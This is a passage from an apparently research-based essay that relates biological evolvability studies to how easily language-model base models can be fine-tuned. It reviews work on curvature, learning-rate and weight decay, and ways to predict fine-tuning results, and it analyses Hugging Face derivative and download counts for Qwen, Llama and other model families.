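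McBride and colleagues grew one population from each of 12 robust and 12 less robust viruses for 50 generations. Every fifth generation, they heated the viruses to 45°C for five minutes, which leaves about 80% of ordinary φ6 viruses unable to produce offspring. The two groups survived heating about equally well at the start (14.9% and 13.5%), but survival improved significantly more in the robust group. Without the heat treatment, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they changed.

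This is good evidence that robustness can help, but the difference in robustness was not statistically significant among the 24 viruses in this experiment, though it was clear in the earlier set of 60. Draghi and colleagues add that comparing a high-robustness group with a low-robustness group cannot show whether an intermediate level would do better than either.

A protein must fold into the right shape to work, and many mutations that give it a new function also make the fold less stable. In *Protein stability promotes evolvability* (2006), Bloom, Labthavikul and colleagues showed in simulations that a protein with extra stability can accept a wider range of useful mutations and still fold. They then mutated two versions of an enzyme, cytochrome P450 BM3, one barely stable and the other resistant to heat. Mutants of the stable version were more likely to have new or improved functions.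 Some functions, such as modifying the anti-inflammatory drug naproxen, appeared only in mutants of the stable version, because the mutations they required were too destabilising for the other.

In Wagner's RNA study, robustness meant keeping a molecule's shape and evolvability meant finding new ones, so the two were bound to conflict within a single sequence. But robustness in one trait can make it safer to change another, as in the enzyme and virus experiments. The enzyme had to keep its fold while its function changed, and the virus had to keep reproducing while it became more tolerant of heat.

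### Can natural selection favour evolvability?

Even if robustness helps organisms adapt, it may not have spread for that reason. In *Is evolvability evolvable?*, Pigliucci (2008) asks whether evolvability is a product of natural selection or a by-product of other processes. The main objection to the first explanation is that selection can't favor a trait for its future benefits. A mutation that would only help a bacterium's descendants five hundred generations from now gives the bacterium no advantage today, and if it is at all harmful in the meantime, it will probably disappear long before it becomes useful.

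Some traits avoid this objection because they are useful immediately. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* reports an experiment that evolved P450 proteins in populations of different sizes, with the same mutation rate and the same requirement to keep working. Proteins from the larger population became more stable and more robust. Nothing in the experiment rewarded new functions, but stability also makes those easier to evolve.

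*Adaptive evolvability through direct selection instead of indirect, second-order selection* (Wagner, 2022) distinguishes direct selection of this kind from indirect selection, in which a trait spreads because descendants that carry it adapt better. It can be hard to tell whether selection was involved at all. Tawfeeq and colleagues report that biologists still dispute whether selection favored Hsp90's buffering of mutations or the buffering is a side effect of its work on other proteins. Some critics suspect that disabling almost any gene would reveal hidden variation.

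The clearest evidence for indirect selection comes from *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population* (Woods, Barrick and colleagues, 2011). The researchers revived four frozen bacteria from generation 500 of the population. Two belonged to a lineage that later took over, and two belonged to lineages that later died out. At generation 500, the eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers, and they would have gone extinct within about 350 generations if that gap had stayed the same.

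The winners might have been lucky, so the researchers replayed this stretch of evolution ten times from each of the four bacteria. After 883 generations, the winners' descendants were on average about 2.1% fitter than the losers' descendants. The mutation rates of the winners and losers were not noticeably different. The losers had an early mutation in a gene called topA that helped at the time but cancelled most or all of the benefit of later mutations in another gene, spoT. Mutations in spoT appeared in 6 of the 20 evolved bacteria sampled from the winners' descendants and in none of the 20 sampled from the losers' descendants. When Woods and colleagues inserted a spoT mutation, it gave a large advantage to one of the winners and no significant advantage to one of the losers.

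Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, set up an experiment that selected for evolvability. *Pseudomonas fluorescens* bacteria have one form that makes cellulose and grows as a mat on the surface of a liquid, and another that makes no cellulose. The researchers required lineages to switch repeatedly between these forms by mutation, allowing six days for a switch in one direction and three for the other. Any lineage that failed to switch in time died out and was replaced by a copy of a surviving lineage.

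The experiment used four groups of eight lineages. In one group, a lineage evolved a repeated sequence of seven DNA letters inside a gene that controls cellulose production. Cells often gain or lose copies of such repeats when they copy their DNA, and here each mistake could turn the gene off or on. By the end of the main experiment, these mutations had become about 10,000 times more frequent in that gene but not elsewhere. As the repeats became common, the share of lineages that died at each switch fell from 26% to 10%. In two other groups, bacteria with higher mutation rates across the whole genome took over, and the fourth group died out.

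The lineage with the repeats also gained an unplanned advantage. Switches that used the repeats came with additional mutations 21% of the time, compared with 6% for other switches, and some of these mutations improved fitness. Barnett and colleagues suggest that bacteria that switch early have more time to adapt to other features of their surroundings.

The Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight* (2025) describes the result as evolution appearing to gain foresight, but "memory" might be a better word. The bacteria repeatedly faced the same two challenges, and lineages that had inherited a good way of switching survived. The mutations that led to the repeats had also helped the cells at the time, so selection never had to favour mutations that would only be useful later. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions were contrived and that such strict selection on lineages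 is probably rare in nature, though disease-causing bacteria may face something similar when evading the immune system.

### Random mutations and chosen changes

These organisms mutated mostly at random and could not choose where to start. A downstream developer chooses both the base model and the training data, then uses a procedure that calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error on those data. In a model with a billion weights, a random change would typically have only about 0.00003 of its length in any one direction (one divided by the square root of a billion), whereas fine-tuning can move towards the wanted behaviour from the first step.

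The best level of robustness in the model by Draghi and colleagues depends on the time a population spends waiting for the right random mutation, so it has no direct counterpart in fine-tuning. A base model could be unaffected by nearly every random change to its weights and still learn quickly, because the weight changes made in training are not random. Only the extreme case clearly carries over, since a model whose outputs stayed the same whatever happened to its weights could not learn.

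Most of the advantage of large genotype networks is also lost, because it appears as a population spreads out and its members come to have different neighbours, whereas everyone who downloads a base model begins with the same weights. A big family of derivatives does contain some of this variety. The hobbyist might find that somebody's fine-tune for commenting on poker hands learns to comment on chess faster than the base model does. They would find this out by searching a repository and trying the model, which is much faster than waiting for harmless mutations to accumulate.

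There is also little reason to expect robust models to start slowly and catch up later, as the robust programs in Avida did. Elena and Sanjuán attribute that pattern to harmful mutations that selection failed to remove, whereas a developer can discard a bad training run. The starting point should also matter more in fine-tuning than in Wagner's long random searches, because a short training run on four hundred chess games will not take a model through dozens of unrelated forms.

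The protein result applies best to AI models because it depends least on randomness. The mutations an enzyme needs to modify naproxen would ruin the less stable enzyme even if an engineer chose them deliberately. The nearest equivalent of a stable protein is probably a base model with low curvature, like the one Watts and colleagues trained. The simulations by Jiang and colleagues are also relevant because each of a language model's weights, like each gene in those simulations, can contribute to several abilities. In both the proteins and the simulations, robustness allows more change before existing functions fail, but this does not imply that a robust model learns a new task in fewer steps.

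When the behaviour that persists is the one the developer wants to change, robustness hinders evolvability, much as it does in a single RNA sequence.

The *E. coli* experiment also supports the conclusion that an early improvement can block later ones, so the best performer today may have less potential than a rival. This effect does not depend on random mutation, and Han and colleagues occasionally saw it in the language models they trained. But Woods and colleagues studied only four bacteria from one population, so neither result suggests that developers should generally prefer the weaker model.

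The objection about foresight is much weaker when people do the selecting. A hobbyist who fine-tunes two models and keeps the one that adapted better is selecting directly for evolvability, because they wanted a model that adapts well. Makers can also train a model to be easy to fine-tune before anyone asks for that.

Developers may reward only a narrow kind of adaptability in this way. The bacteria in Barnett and colleagues' experiment became extremely good at the particular switch they had to make repeatedly. If most developers want to change a model's tone or the format of its answers, their choices will favour models that make those changes easily, but such a model could still be hard to teach Welsh contract law. Developers are also likely to select less strictly than the experiment did, since they have other reasons for choosing a base model.

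## What makes one base model easier to fine-tune than another?

Developers can favour adaptable base models only if some models are more adaptable than others and a trial can show it. Adaptability is hard to measure because the result depends on how the tester trains each model as well as on the model itself.

### Measuring fine-tunability fairly

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models to follow instructions, then measured learning by their scores on that task and forgetting by their scores on ten standard tests of reasoning, common sense and knowledge.

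The learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each training step, is the setting most likely to make the comparison unfair. Suppose the hobbyist trains both models at a low learning rate. Model A scores 60 on chess commentary and 78 on history, while model B scores 50 and 79, so A looks easier to fine-tune. At a higher rate, both models reach 70 on chess, but A falls to 60 on history and B only to 74. B is the better choice for a hobbyist who needs a chess score of 70, because it keeps more of its history score, but the low-rate trial alone would have favored A.

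The learning rate also affects forgetting directly. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* reports experiments on four models of about a billion parameters each. Runs with a higher rate lost more general ability than runs with a lower one, even when both reached the same error on the new task's training data.

Springer and colleagues therefore tuned the learning rate separately for each model and kept the run with the best score on the new task. Many developers would do the same, but this method can select a run that scores a fraction of a point higher on the new task and performs much worse elsewhere. In their largest experiments, Watts and colleagues instead chose settings that brought both models to the same error on the new task, then compared how much performance each had lost elsewhere.

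### How longer pretraining can make a model fragile

Makers have strong reasons to pretrain small models for a long time, since a small model is cheap to run and more data keeps improving it. Springer and colleagues tested how this affects later fine-tuning, using checkpoints of OLMo-1B (copies saved at different points in its training). After instruction training, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens performed worse than the one at 2.3 trillion, as described earlier, and only about as well as the one at 1.5 trillion.

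The harm depended on the task. When the researchers trained the same checkpoints to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving the image scores. But the later checkpoints lost more of their earlier abilities, and they scored lower than earlier ones on a test of everyday physical reasoning.

These checkpoints all came from one training run in which the learning rate was falling, so the later ones had a lower learning rate as well as more training text. To remove that difference, the researchers pretrained their own small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens and ended every run with the learning rate at zero.

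They first changed the weights at random, without any fine-tuning:

θ̃ = θ + ε, where ε ~ N(0, γ²Σ)

Here θ is the model's weights and ε is random noise from a normal distribution. Σ matches the noise to the spread of the model's initial random weights, and γ sets the amount of noise. The researchers measured how much worse the noise made the model at predicting ordinary web text. For any fixed γ, the damage grew steadily with the length of pretraining.

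Longer pretraining thus improved the original model but also increased the damage from noise. At first the improvement was larger, so the noisy model's error fell. Later the extra damage was larger, so the error rose, producing a U-shaped curve. With more noise, the error started rising after fewer tokens.

Springer and colleagues explain the U shape with a very simple network that learns one feature of its data at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² of error, but it also gives the noise something new to damage, which adds at least 2dγ²σ, where d is the number of inputs. Suppose there are three features, with strengths 3, 2 and 0.5, and 2dγ² equals 1. Taking the damage at its minimum, and leaving out a constant that is the same in every row, the errors are:

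| Features learned | Error before noise | Damage from noise | Error after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.25 | 0 | 13.25 |
| One | 4.25 | 3 | 7.25 |
| Two | 0.25 | 5 | 5.25 |
| Three | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The third feature improves the network slightly, but it does more harm than good once noise is added. Something similar may happen late in pretraining, when a language model is mostly learning minor details, though real models are far more complicated than this network.

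The researchers then repeated the experiment by fine-tuning on six real tasks instead of adding random noise. At a fixed learning rate, forgetting again grew with longer pretraining. When they tuned the learning rate for each model, error on web text still eventually rose with longer pretraining for four of the six tasks, including mathematics and Python code, while error on the new task eventually rose for only two. The long-pretrained models could mostly still learn new tasks, and fine-tuning mainly damaged their existing abilities.

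A developer can limit that damage by using a lower learning rate or by penalising changes to the original weights, but either measure can prevent the model from learning the new task properly. Springer and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on how quickly the best learning rate for the new task falls as pretraining gets longer. If it falls quickly, the smaller steps offset the greater sensitivity and the model loses no performance. If it falls slowly, the model learns the new task but loses other abilities. If it stays constant, performance can decline on both the new task and other tasks.

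The main limit on these results is model size, since the effect did not appear in OLMo-7B. But that model was trained on 3 trillion tokens, only about 430 per parameter, whereas the effect in OLMo-1B began at around 2,500. If the effect depends on this ratio, a seven-billion-parameter model would need more than 17 trillion tokens to show it. This is a guess based on two models, and larger models may instead be less susceptible. *EvoLM* (2025) cites earlier work in which the gains from fine-tuning depended more on a model's size than on the amount of pretraining data.

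Watts and colleagues also saw forgetting grow with pretraining, in models of up to 150 million parameters, although three of them had worked on the original study. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) instead tests whether a small disturbance during fine-tuning sends a model towards a different solution. Longer pretraining made small image models more stable in this sense, but could make language models less stable, including OLMo when trained on mathematics problems.

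### Token count or learning-rate decay?

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, because smaller steps let the model reach a lower error. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* attributes the fragility to this decay rather than to the number of tokens alone.

The best evidence comes from SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and Apertus, with 8 billion. Their makers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end, so the effect of more training text can be separated from the effect of lowering the rate. The researchers estimated curvature by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. In both models, curvature stayed steady while the rate was constant, even as the amount of training text grew, and rose sharply when the rate fell. Forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at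 the same point in SmolLM3. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that lowering the rate is the cause.

Learning-rate decay could still explain why Springer and colleagues' small models were more fragile after longer training runs, even though every run ended at a learning rate of zero. The schedule lowered the rate gradually over the whole run, so a model trained on 32 times as many tokens also took many more steps at low rates.

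In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with and without learning rate decay. Some models also went through mid-training, an extra stage on more carefully selected text. They then fine-tuned each model on the same instruction data at a wide range of learning rates and tested it on skills such as instruction following, truthfulness and general knowledge. The table shows how many points the model without decay scored above or below the best model with decay.

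| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, with mid-training | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion, with mid-training | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The gains are small, and a difference of 0.3 points could easily be chance, but the order reverses in all six rows. Models with decay also had two to three times the curvature. Among the one-billion-parameter models, higher curvature went with lower scores after fine-tuning (correlation −0.709), though there were only a handful of models.

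These experiments make it likely that decay contributes to fragility, including in models large enough to be useful. They don't show whether token count also matters, because testing that would require fine-tuning models from constant-rate runs of several lengths. The SmolLM3 checkpoints come closest to such a test, and their results better support decay as the explanation.

### Training for low curvature

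If curvature is the problem, a model's developer can train the model to reduce it. Watts and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimization. Each step of this method moves the weights slightly in the direction that increases the error, calculates an update at that point, and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights that still work well when changed slightly.

In a model with 60 million parameters, fine-tuning on code raised the error on ordinary text by about 0.5 after standard pretraining and by 0.1 after the low-curvature method. The advantage remained when the researchers compared models that had equal error before fine-tuning, which suggests that it didn't arise merely because the method slows learning. On code, music and mathematics data, the standard models became more fragile once they passed a certain level of quality, while the low-curvature models kept improving.

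Simpler changes to pretraining also helped. Lowering the learning rate over only the last 5% of pretraining, the shortest period tested, gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting, although 20% gave the best model before fine-tuning. A higher peak learning rate helped too, even when it made the base model worse.

The full method roughly doubles the computation needed for pretraining. Using it only in the last tenth of the run kept much of the benefit while adding about 10% to the computation, and the researchers applied this shorter version to OLMo-2-1B. Besides the improvement on mathematics described earlier, it reduced forgetting by 35% when they trained the model to follow instructions. It gave no improvement on a collection of music texts, and they don't know why. Lower curvature therefore helps with many tasks but does not guarantee less forgetting on any particular one.

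### Weight decay

Weight decay is a different setting from learning-rate decay, despite the similar name. After each training step, it shrinks every weight slightly:

new weight = weight − (learning rate × λ × weight)

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and the usual weight decay coefficient (λ) of 0.1, weight decay shrinks every weight by 0.003% at each step. Weights that gradient updates don't maintain therefore shrink toward zero.

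Han and colleagues pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with different values of λ and fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including medical questions, reading comprehension and safety training. They pretrained on either 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the most efficient use of a fixed computing budget, or 140, which is closer to what developers do when they want a small model to be as good as possible. The last two columns of the table show which of the λ values they tried was best by each measure. The measure after fine-tuning is the average over six reasoning tasks.

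| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best λ for pretraining error | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, a developer who chose weight decay by pretraining error alone would set it too low for later fine-tuning. The exception is the largest model, where the two measures agree. Higher weight decay generally still helped when the other training settings changed, but more was not always better, and very large values badly damaged the base model.

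It is less clear why weight decay helps. Han and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Models trained with more weight decay organised information in a way that simple classifiers could use more easily, for example to sort film reviews into positive and negative. Their error on training text was also closer to their error on new text, which suggests that they had memorised less. Neither finding shows that weight decay reduces forgetting, because the researchers scored each model only on the task it had just learned.

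Even 140 tokens per parameter is low by current standards. Springer and colleagues note that Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter. The best value of λ fell as training increased from 20 to 140 tokens per parameter, and it may keep falling beyond that. Han and colleagues warn that for very large models, or very long pretraining, a lower pretraining error may be worth more than the added plasticity.

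These studies can look more contradictory than they are because they use "plasticity" in different senses. Unlike Han and colleagues, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* uses it to mean a tendency to learn new things and lose old ones, so it describes overtrained models as more plastic. A model could be highly plastic in that sense and still be a poor choice for the hobbyist.

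### Predicting how a model will respond

Few downstream developers know what learning rate or weight decay a model's maker used, so they need a test that works on the finished model and takes less compute than fine-tuning every candidate.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, found that a base model's score on common multiple-choice knowledge tests such as MMLU was a poor predictor of how well its instruction-tuned version handled medical conversations. A base model can't easily hold such a conversation, so they asked it to pick the better of two answers instead. One answer met every item on a list of requirements, and the other was written to break some of them. For example, both might explain a child's fever clearly, but only one would include when to call a doctor.

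The researchers built 28,683 such pairs, covering medicine, law, finance, complicated instructions and creative writing. Across 16 base models, from 4 billion to about a trillion parameters, the scores correlated at above 0.90 with the performance of the instruction-tuned versions. As a further check, the researchers trained three of the models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying examples to copy. After this training, Qwen3-4B outperformed the larger Qwen2.5-7B, as its higher score had predicted.

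This result is useful for choosing the best final model, but it is weaker evidence about fine-tunability. Large models tend to do well both before and after fine-tuning, and a developer good at pretraining is probably good at post-training too, so a high correlation is not surprising. The test also predicts only final quality, not how much a model gains or loses from fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B picked the better answer in only 41.4% of the easiest pairs, which is worse than guessing. It may have struggled more with the test's format than with judging the answers. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models.

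A more direct approach is to train the model a little and see what changes. In *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) did four short, standard training runs on separate copies of a model and measured how each run affected five abilities. They used the results to predict how the model would respond to other training.

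They also prove that current scores cannot be enough to predict the effect of training whenever models with equal scores respond to it differently. Suppose two models have identical scores, and the same training would raise one model's score by 6 points and lower the other's by 2. A prediction based only on the scores has to be the same for both, so the best compromise is to predict a gain of 2 points, which is wrong by 4 points for each model.

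The researchers fixed their predictions for two unfamiliar models before seeing the results. For GLM-4-9B, the short trials cut the average squared error by 72% or 78%, depending on the method, compared with predictions from current scores alone. For Granite-3.1-8B, the typical error fell from 1.172 to 0.544. The method that did best on GLM-4-9B still predicted the wrong direction of change in science, so a good prediction can mislead someone who cares about one subject.

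*TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts the result of a fine-tuning run from its first 100 steps and a description of the training data. The researchers carried out more than 1,300 runs with adapters on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and kept 370 aside to test the predictor, and 95% of its predictions for those runs were within 3 percentage points of the real score. The predictor partly relies on how much the error changes when the weights move slightly, much like the noise test of Springer and colleagues. It compares datasets and training settings for a model already chosen, so the hobbyist could use it to decide whether four hundred chess games are enough, but would need another test to choose between models A and B.

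### Why robust weights leave more room to learn

Rearranging the approximation for forgetting by Watts and colleagues shows how robustness can help a model adapt. A developer who can accept a fixed amount of forgetting can move the weights by at most

size of change = √(2 × acceptable forgetting ÷ curvature)

Halving the curvature allows a change about 41% larger, and quartering it allows one twice as large. These figures are only a rough guide, because in real runs the approximation usually overestimated forgetting and became less accurate at high fine-tuning rates.

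A base model can be robust in what it already does and still learn a new task quickly, because the error on old material and the error on the new task are different functions of the same weights. By the end of pretraining, the error on old material is close to a minimum. If that minimum is wide, meaning the curvature around it is low, small changes to the weights do little harm. The error on a new task, such as chess commentary, can still slope steeply downwards because the model has not learned the task yet.

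The experiments mostly fit this account. The low-curvature models of Watts and colleagues forgot less after learning equally well, and the models trained without learning-rate decay scored higher after fine-tuning. So robustness that preserves old abilities when weights change does help models adapt, at least in models of up to about 8 billion parameters. It is still uncertain how much this matters for adapters, which most hobbyists use, because adapters already restrict how the weights can change, and Watts and colleagues leave open whether low curvature helps with them.

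Downstream developers can also make up for some fragility themselves. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the OLMo-1B checkpoints of Springer and colleagues to compare ways of moving from pretraining to instruction training. Shifting gradually from one to the other, or mixing some pretraining text into the new data throughout, reduced the harm from overtraining while the models still learned the new task well. Hobbyists who start with a robust base model can avoid these methods, which take extra computation and access to suitable text, and few makers publish their pretraining data.

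This advantage is easy to overlook when choosing a model. Before fine-tuning, the low-curvature OLMo-2-1B averaged 42.9 on standard tests and the ordinary version averaged 43.2, so the more adaptable model would place slightly lower in a public ranking of base models.

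## Which base models attract the most derivatives?

Public rankings of base models measure test scores, so researchers mostly estimate how many people build with a model by counting its derivatives on Hugging Face. Alibaba's Qwen models have the most derivatives in recent totals. The size of their lead depends heavily on which derivatives are counted, and under some counts they have no lead.

### From Mistral to Llama to Qwen

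The maker whose models attracted the most new derivatives changed twice between late 2023 and early 2026. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT and calculated each maker's monthly share of new derivatives. Mistral peaked at 57% in December 2023. Meta, which makes the Llama models, peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

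These shares count only fine-tunes and adapters that have been downloaded more than five times and whose uploader named one of the listed models as the parent in the base_model field. Lambert and Brand also exclude copies converted to GGUF or MLX, two file formats for running models on personal computers, because people make so many of these from popular small models.

Suppose the hobbyist publishes the chess adapter, then adds its changes to the base model's weights and publishes the complete model. Two strangers each convert that model to GGUF. A full count would include four derivatives from one evening's training. Lambert and Brand would leave out both conversions, and would also leave out the adapter and the complete model if neither had reached six downloads.

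*8 plots that explain the state of open models*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, treats passing the download threshold as a sign of a meaningful fine-tune. The threshold is low, since an uploader can pass it by downloading the same file six times. Lambert and Brand say Qwen first became the leading base model in June 2024, but they attribute that month's spike mostly to spam that got past the filter. Meta led in the second half of 2024, so Qwen's lasting lead must have begun later.

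The 69% may also slightly overstate Qwen's usual share, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that same month. Lambert and Brand describe a steadier pattern from May 2025 onwards, with Qwen at 40% or more and growing slowly, still far above Meta and Google at about 10% each.

### Why the totals for Qwen differ

Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models in its August 2026 report, which Constellation Research quotes. It put Qwen's total at 2.6 times that of all Meta's models and 4.7 times that of Llama alone, which works out at roughly 58,000 for Meta and 32,000 for Llama.

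The report also found that developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026, so the growth did not come only from bursts after each launch. At that rate, the total would have reached 171,000 to 174,000 by the end of November. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's next report, puts the total at more than 170,000, which is consistent with this estimate.

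Alibaba's own figure, more than 300,000 derivatives, is about twice as high. It comes from a company statement that *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported the day after Hugging Face's August report came out.

Part of the difference probably comes from other platforms. Alibaba publishes Qwen on Hugging Face and on its own repository, ModelScope, as Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* notes. According to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), the download totals differ because Alibaba's figure of over 3 billion covers all platforms, while Hugging Face's figure of about 2.045 billion in 2026 covers only its own site. It also describes the 151,448 derivatives as those on Hugging Face alone, which implies that the derivative counts differ for the same reason. If developers upload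 the same fine-tune to both sites, a combined total may count it twice.

A looser definition could explain even more of the difference. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, but over 200,000 when it included every model tagged with Qwen's name. The wider group may contain fine-tunes of fine-tunes, or models that share only Qwen's network design. If the ratio between the two counts was the same in August, the wider definition would give about 268,000 on Hugging Face, leaving only about 30,000 to come from other platforms. This is a guess, because neither news report describes how Alibaba counted.

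### Adapters, fine-tunes and quantized copies

A mid-2026 snapshot of Hugging Face's records divides the derivatives by kind. It covers models for images, speech and robotics as well as language. Meta has two entries, one under its old name, Facebook, and the table adds them together.

| Maker | All derivatives | Adapters | Full fine-tunes | Quantized copies | Base models with derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
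| Alibaba (Qwen) | 134,553 | 94,320 | 28,908 | 9,564 | 271 |
| Google | 74,703 | 38,865 | 32,433 | 3,187 | 350 |
| Meta | 52,934 | 14,849 | 33,112 | 4,028 | 476 |
| Black Forest Labs | 38,823 | 37,779 | 812 | 211 | 17 |
| Mistral | 13,554 | 5,974 | 4,388 | 2,116 | 55 |
| DeepSeek | 7,439 | 2,100 | 3,131 | 1,748 | 68 |

Qwen leads because of adapters, which make up 70% of its derivatives. Among full fine-tunes it comes third, behind Meta and Google, though Google would be first if Meta's two entries were counted separately. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models, has nearly as many adapters as Google and hardly any full fine-tunes.

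The twenty makers with the most derivatives in the snapshot have about 424,000 in total. Qwen accounts for 32% of that total, 42% of the adapters and 17% of the full fine-tunes. These shares are much lower than the 69% that Lambert and Brand found because the snapshot covers every kind of model and includes uploads from earlier years, when Qwen was new or did not exist.

Age probably also helps explain why Meta and Google attract so many full fine-tunes. Both have released hundreds of small models over many years, for jobs such as classifying text or recognising speech, and people can update all the weights of a small model on modest hardware. Someone with one graphics card would need an adapter for a seven-billion-parameter language model, but could fully fine-tune a model with a hundred million parameters. A maker's mix of adapters and full fine-tunes may therefore reflect the size of its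 models more than how well they respond to training.

The categories are also rough. If the hobbyist adds the adapter's changes to the base model's weights before uploading, the result will usually be listed as a full fine-tune, even though it took no more effort than an adapter. The snapshot shows no merges for any maker, although many exist, so they are either missing or listed as another kind.

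Quantized copies are even harder to count. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, gives 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Alibaba's Qwen team published 54. That is three times the number of quantized copies in the snapshot. Growth over a few months cannot explain the difference, so the two counts must be based on different definitions of a quantized copy or a Qwen model.

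These totals are grouped by maker, but fitness is the expected number of derivatives of a single base model. Qwen's derivatives come from 271 base models, an average of about 500 each. Meta's main entry, which excludes the Facebook one, averages about 540 across 72 base models, and Black Forest Labs averages almost 2,300 across 17. By this measure, the typical Qwen model is not unusually fit, and much of the family's total comes from the number of models Alibaba has released.

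Averages can also mislead in the other direction. When a maker offers the same design in six sizes, developers split among them, so each size has fewer derivatives than a single model would have had. A few very popular models can also account for most of a maker's total. A proper test of selection would compare derivative counts for individual models of similar size, age and purpose.

### Which ancestor gets the credit?

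Counting by maker also requires deciding whose model is the parent. The August report that Constellation Research quotes lists Unsloth as the third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google. Unsloth is a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-train copies of other makers' models. If the hobbyist downloads Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model and names that copy as the parent, the chess model adds to Unsloth's total, although Alibaba did nearly all the work behind its weights. Under Lambert and Brand's rules, the chess model would not count unless Unsloth's copy was on their list. Unsloth is missing from the twenty largest makers in the mid-2026 snapshot, so whoever compiled it must have handled such copies differently.

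Some models have two well-known ancestors. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by training a Qwen model on answers from R1, and by May 2026 the model had 24.7 million downloads. A fine-tune of it has a DeepSeek model as its parent and an Alibaba model as its grandparent.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem in counting downloads. It considers it valid to credit either the adapted model or its base model, and for some analyses it credits the original base model and its developer. The choice should depend on the question. Crediting the original makes sense for measuring how far a set of weights has spread, but the immediate parent is a better guide to developers' preferences because it is the model they picked. Someone who chose the DeepSeek model may have wanted its reasoning style and given no thought to how easily Qwen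 models can be fine-tuned.

### Derivatives that the counts miss or inflate

Training software can make errors in the self-reported base_model field more common for some makers' models than for others. A program that fills in the parent model automatically will give complete records for the models it supports best, while people who write their own training code may leave the field blank.

Software also creates some derivatives with little human involvement. By September 2026, about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face came from a client that identified itself as an AI agent, according to 凤凰网. Those repositories include datasets and applications as well as models, so the share for derivatives could be higher or lower. An agent that tries forty training settings on one base model and uploads every result adds forty derivatives, even though the agent, or the person who instructed it,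 chose the base model only once.

Private derivatives cause the opposite error, an undercount, because companies have little reason to publish a model that gives them an advantage. Interconnects gives the example of Composer, which the coding company Cursor fine-tuned from a large Chinese model. It adds that large open models are crucial to many American start-ups that want to fine-tune models for their own products. A public count therefore probably gives too much weight to hobbyists, students and small models, and too little to the best-funded projects.

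This bias matters for the argument about fine-tunability because the public records could omit many of the people who choose base models most carefully. A company that spends a million dollars on fine-tuning has good reason to test several base models first, while a hobbyist may copy the model named in a tutorial.

### Downloads favour small and old models

Qwen also leads recent language models in downloads, the most common alternative to counting derivatives. By March 2026, Lambert and Brand had recorded 942.1 million downloads of Qwen models and 476.0 million of Llama models. In February 2026, Qwen models had 153.6 million downloads, more than twice the combined total for the next eight major organisations.

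Hugging Face counts a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. Programmers often set up tests that fetch a small model every time they change their code, and each run adds to the total. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Its tests download OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, although hardly anyone has a practical use for it.

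Longpre and colleagues tried to remove this automatic traffic. They counted at most one download per user per day, dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads, and for many analyses ignored downloads more than a year after a model's creation. After this filtering, DeepSeek had 9.6% of downloads among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, and Qwen had 4.6%. An account run by the community around LM Studio, a program for running models on personal computers, had 16.4%, but it repackages other makers' models, so some of those downloads were of Qwen or DeepSeek models.

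The contrast with the raw counts is striking because both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 came out that year. It suggests that repeated and automatic requests account for a good part of Qwen's lead in downloads, though the two studies also cover different sets of models. Lambert and Brand acknowledge that bots and tests inflate the figures for small models, but they find that downloads agree with the other available data on the main trends.

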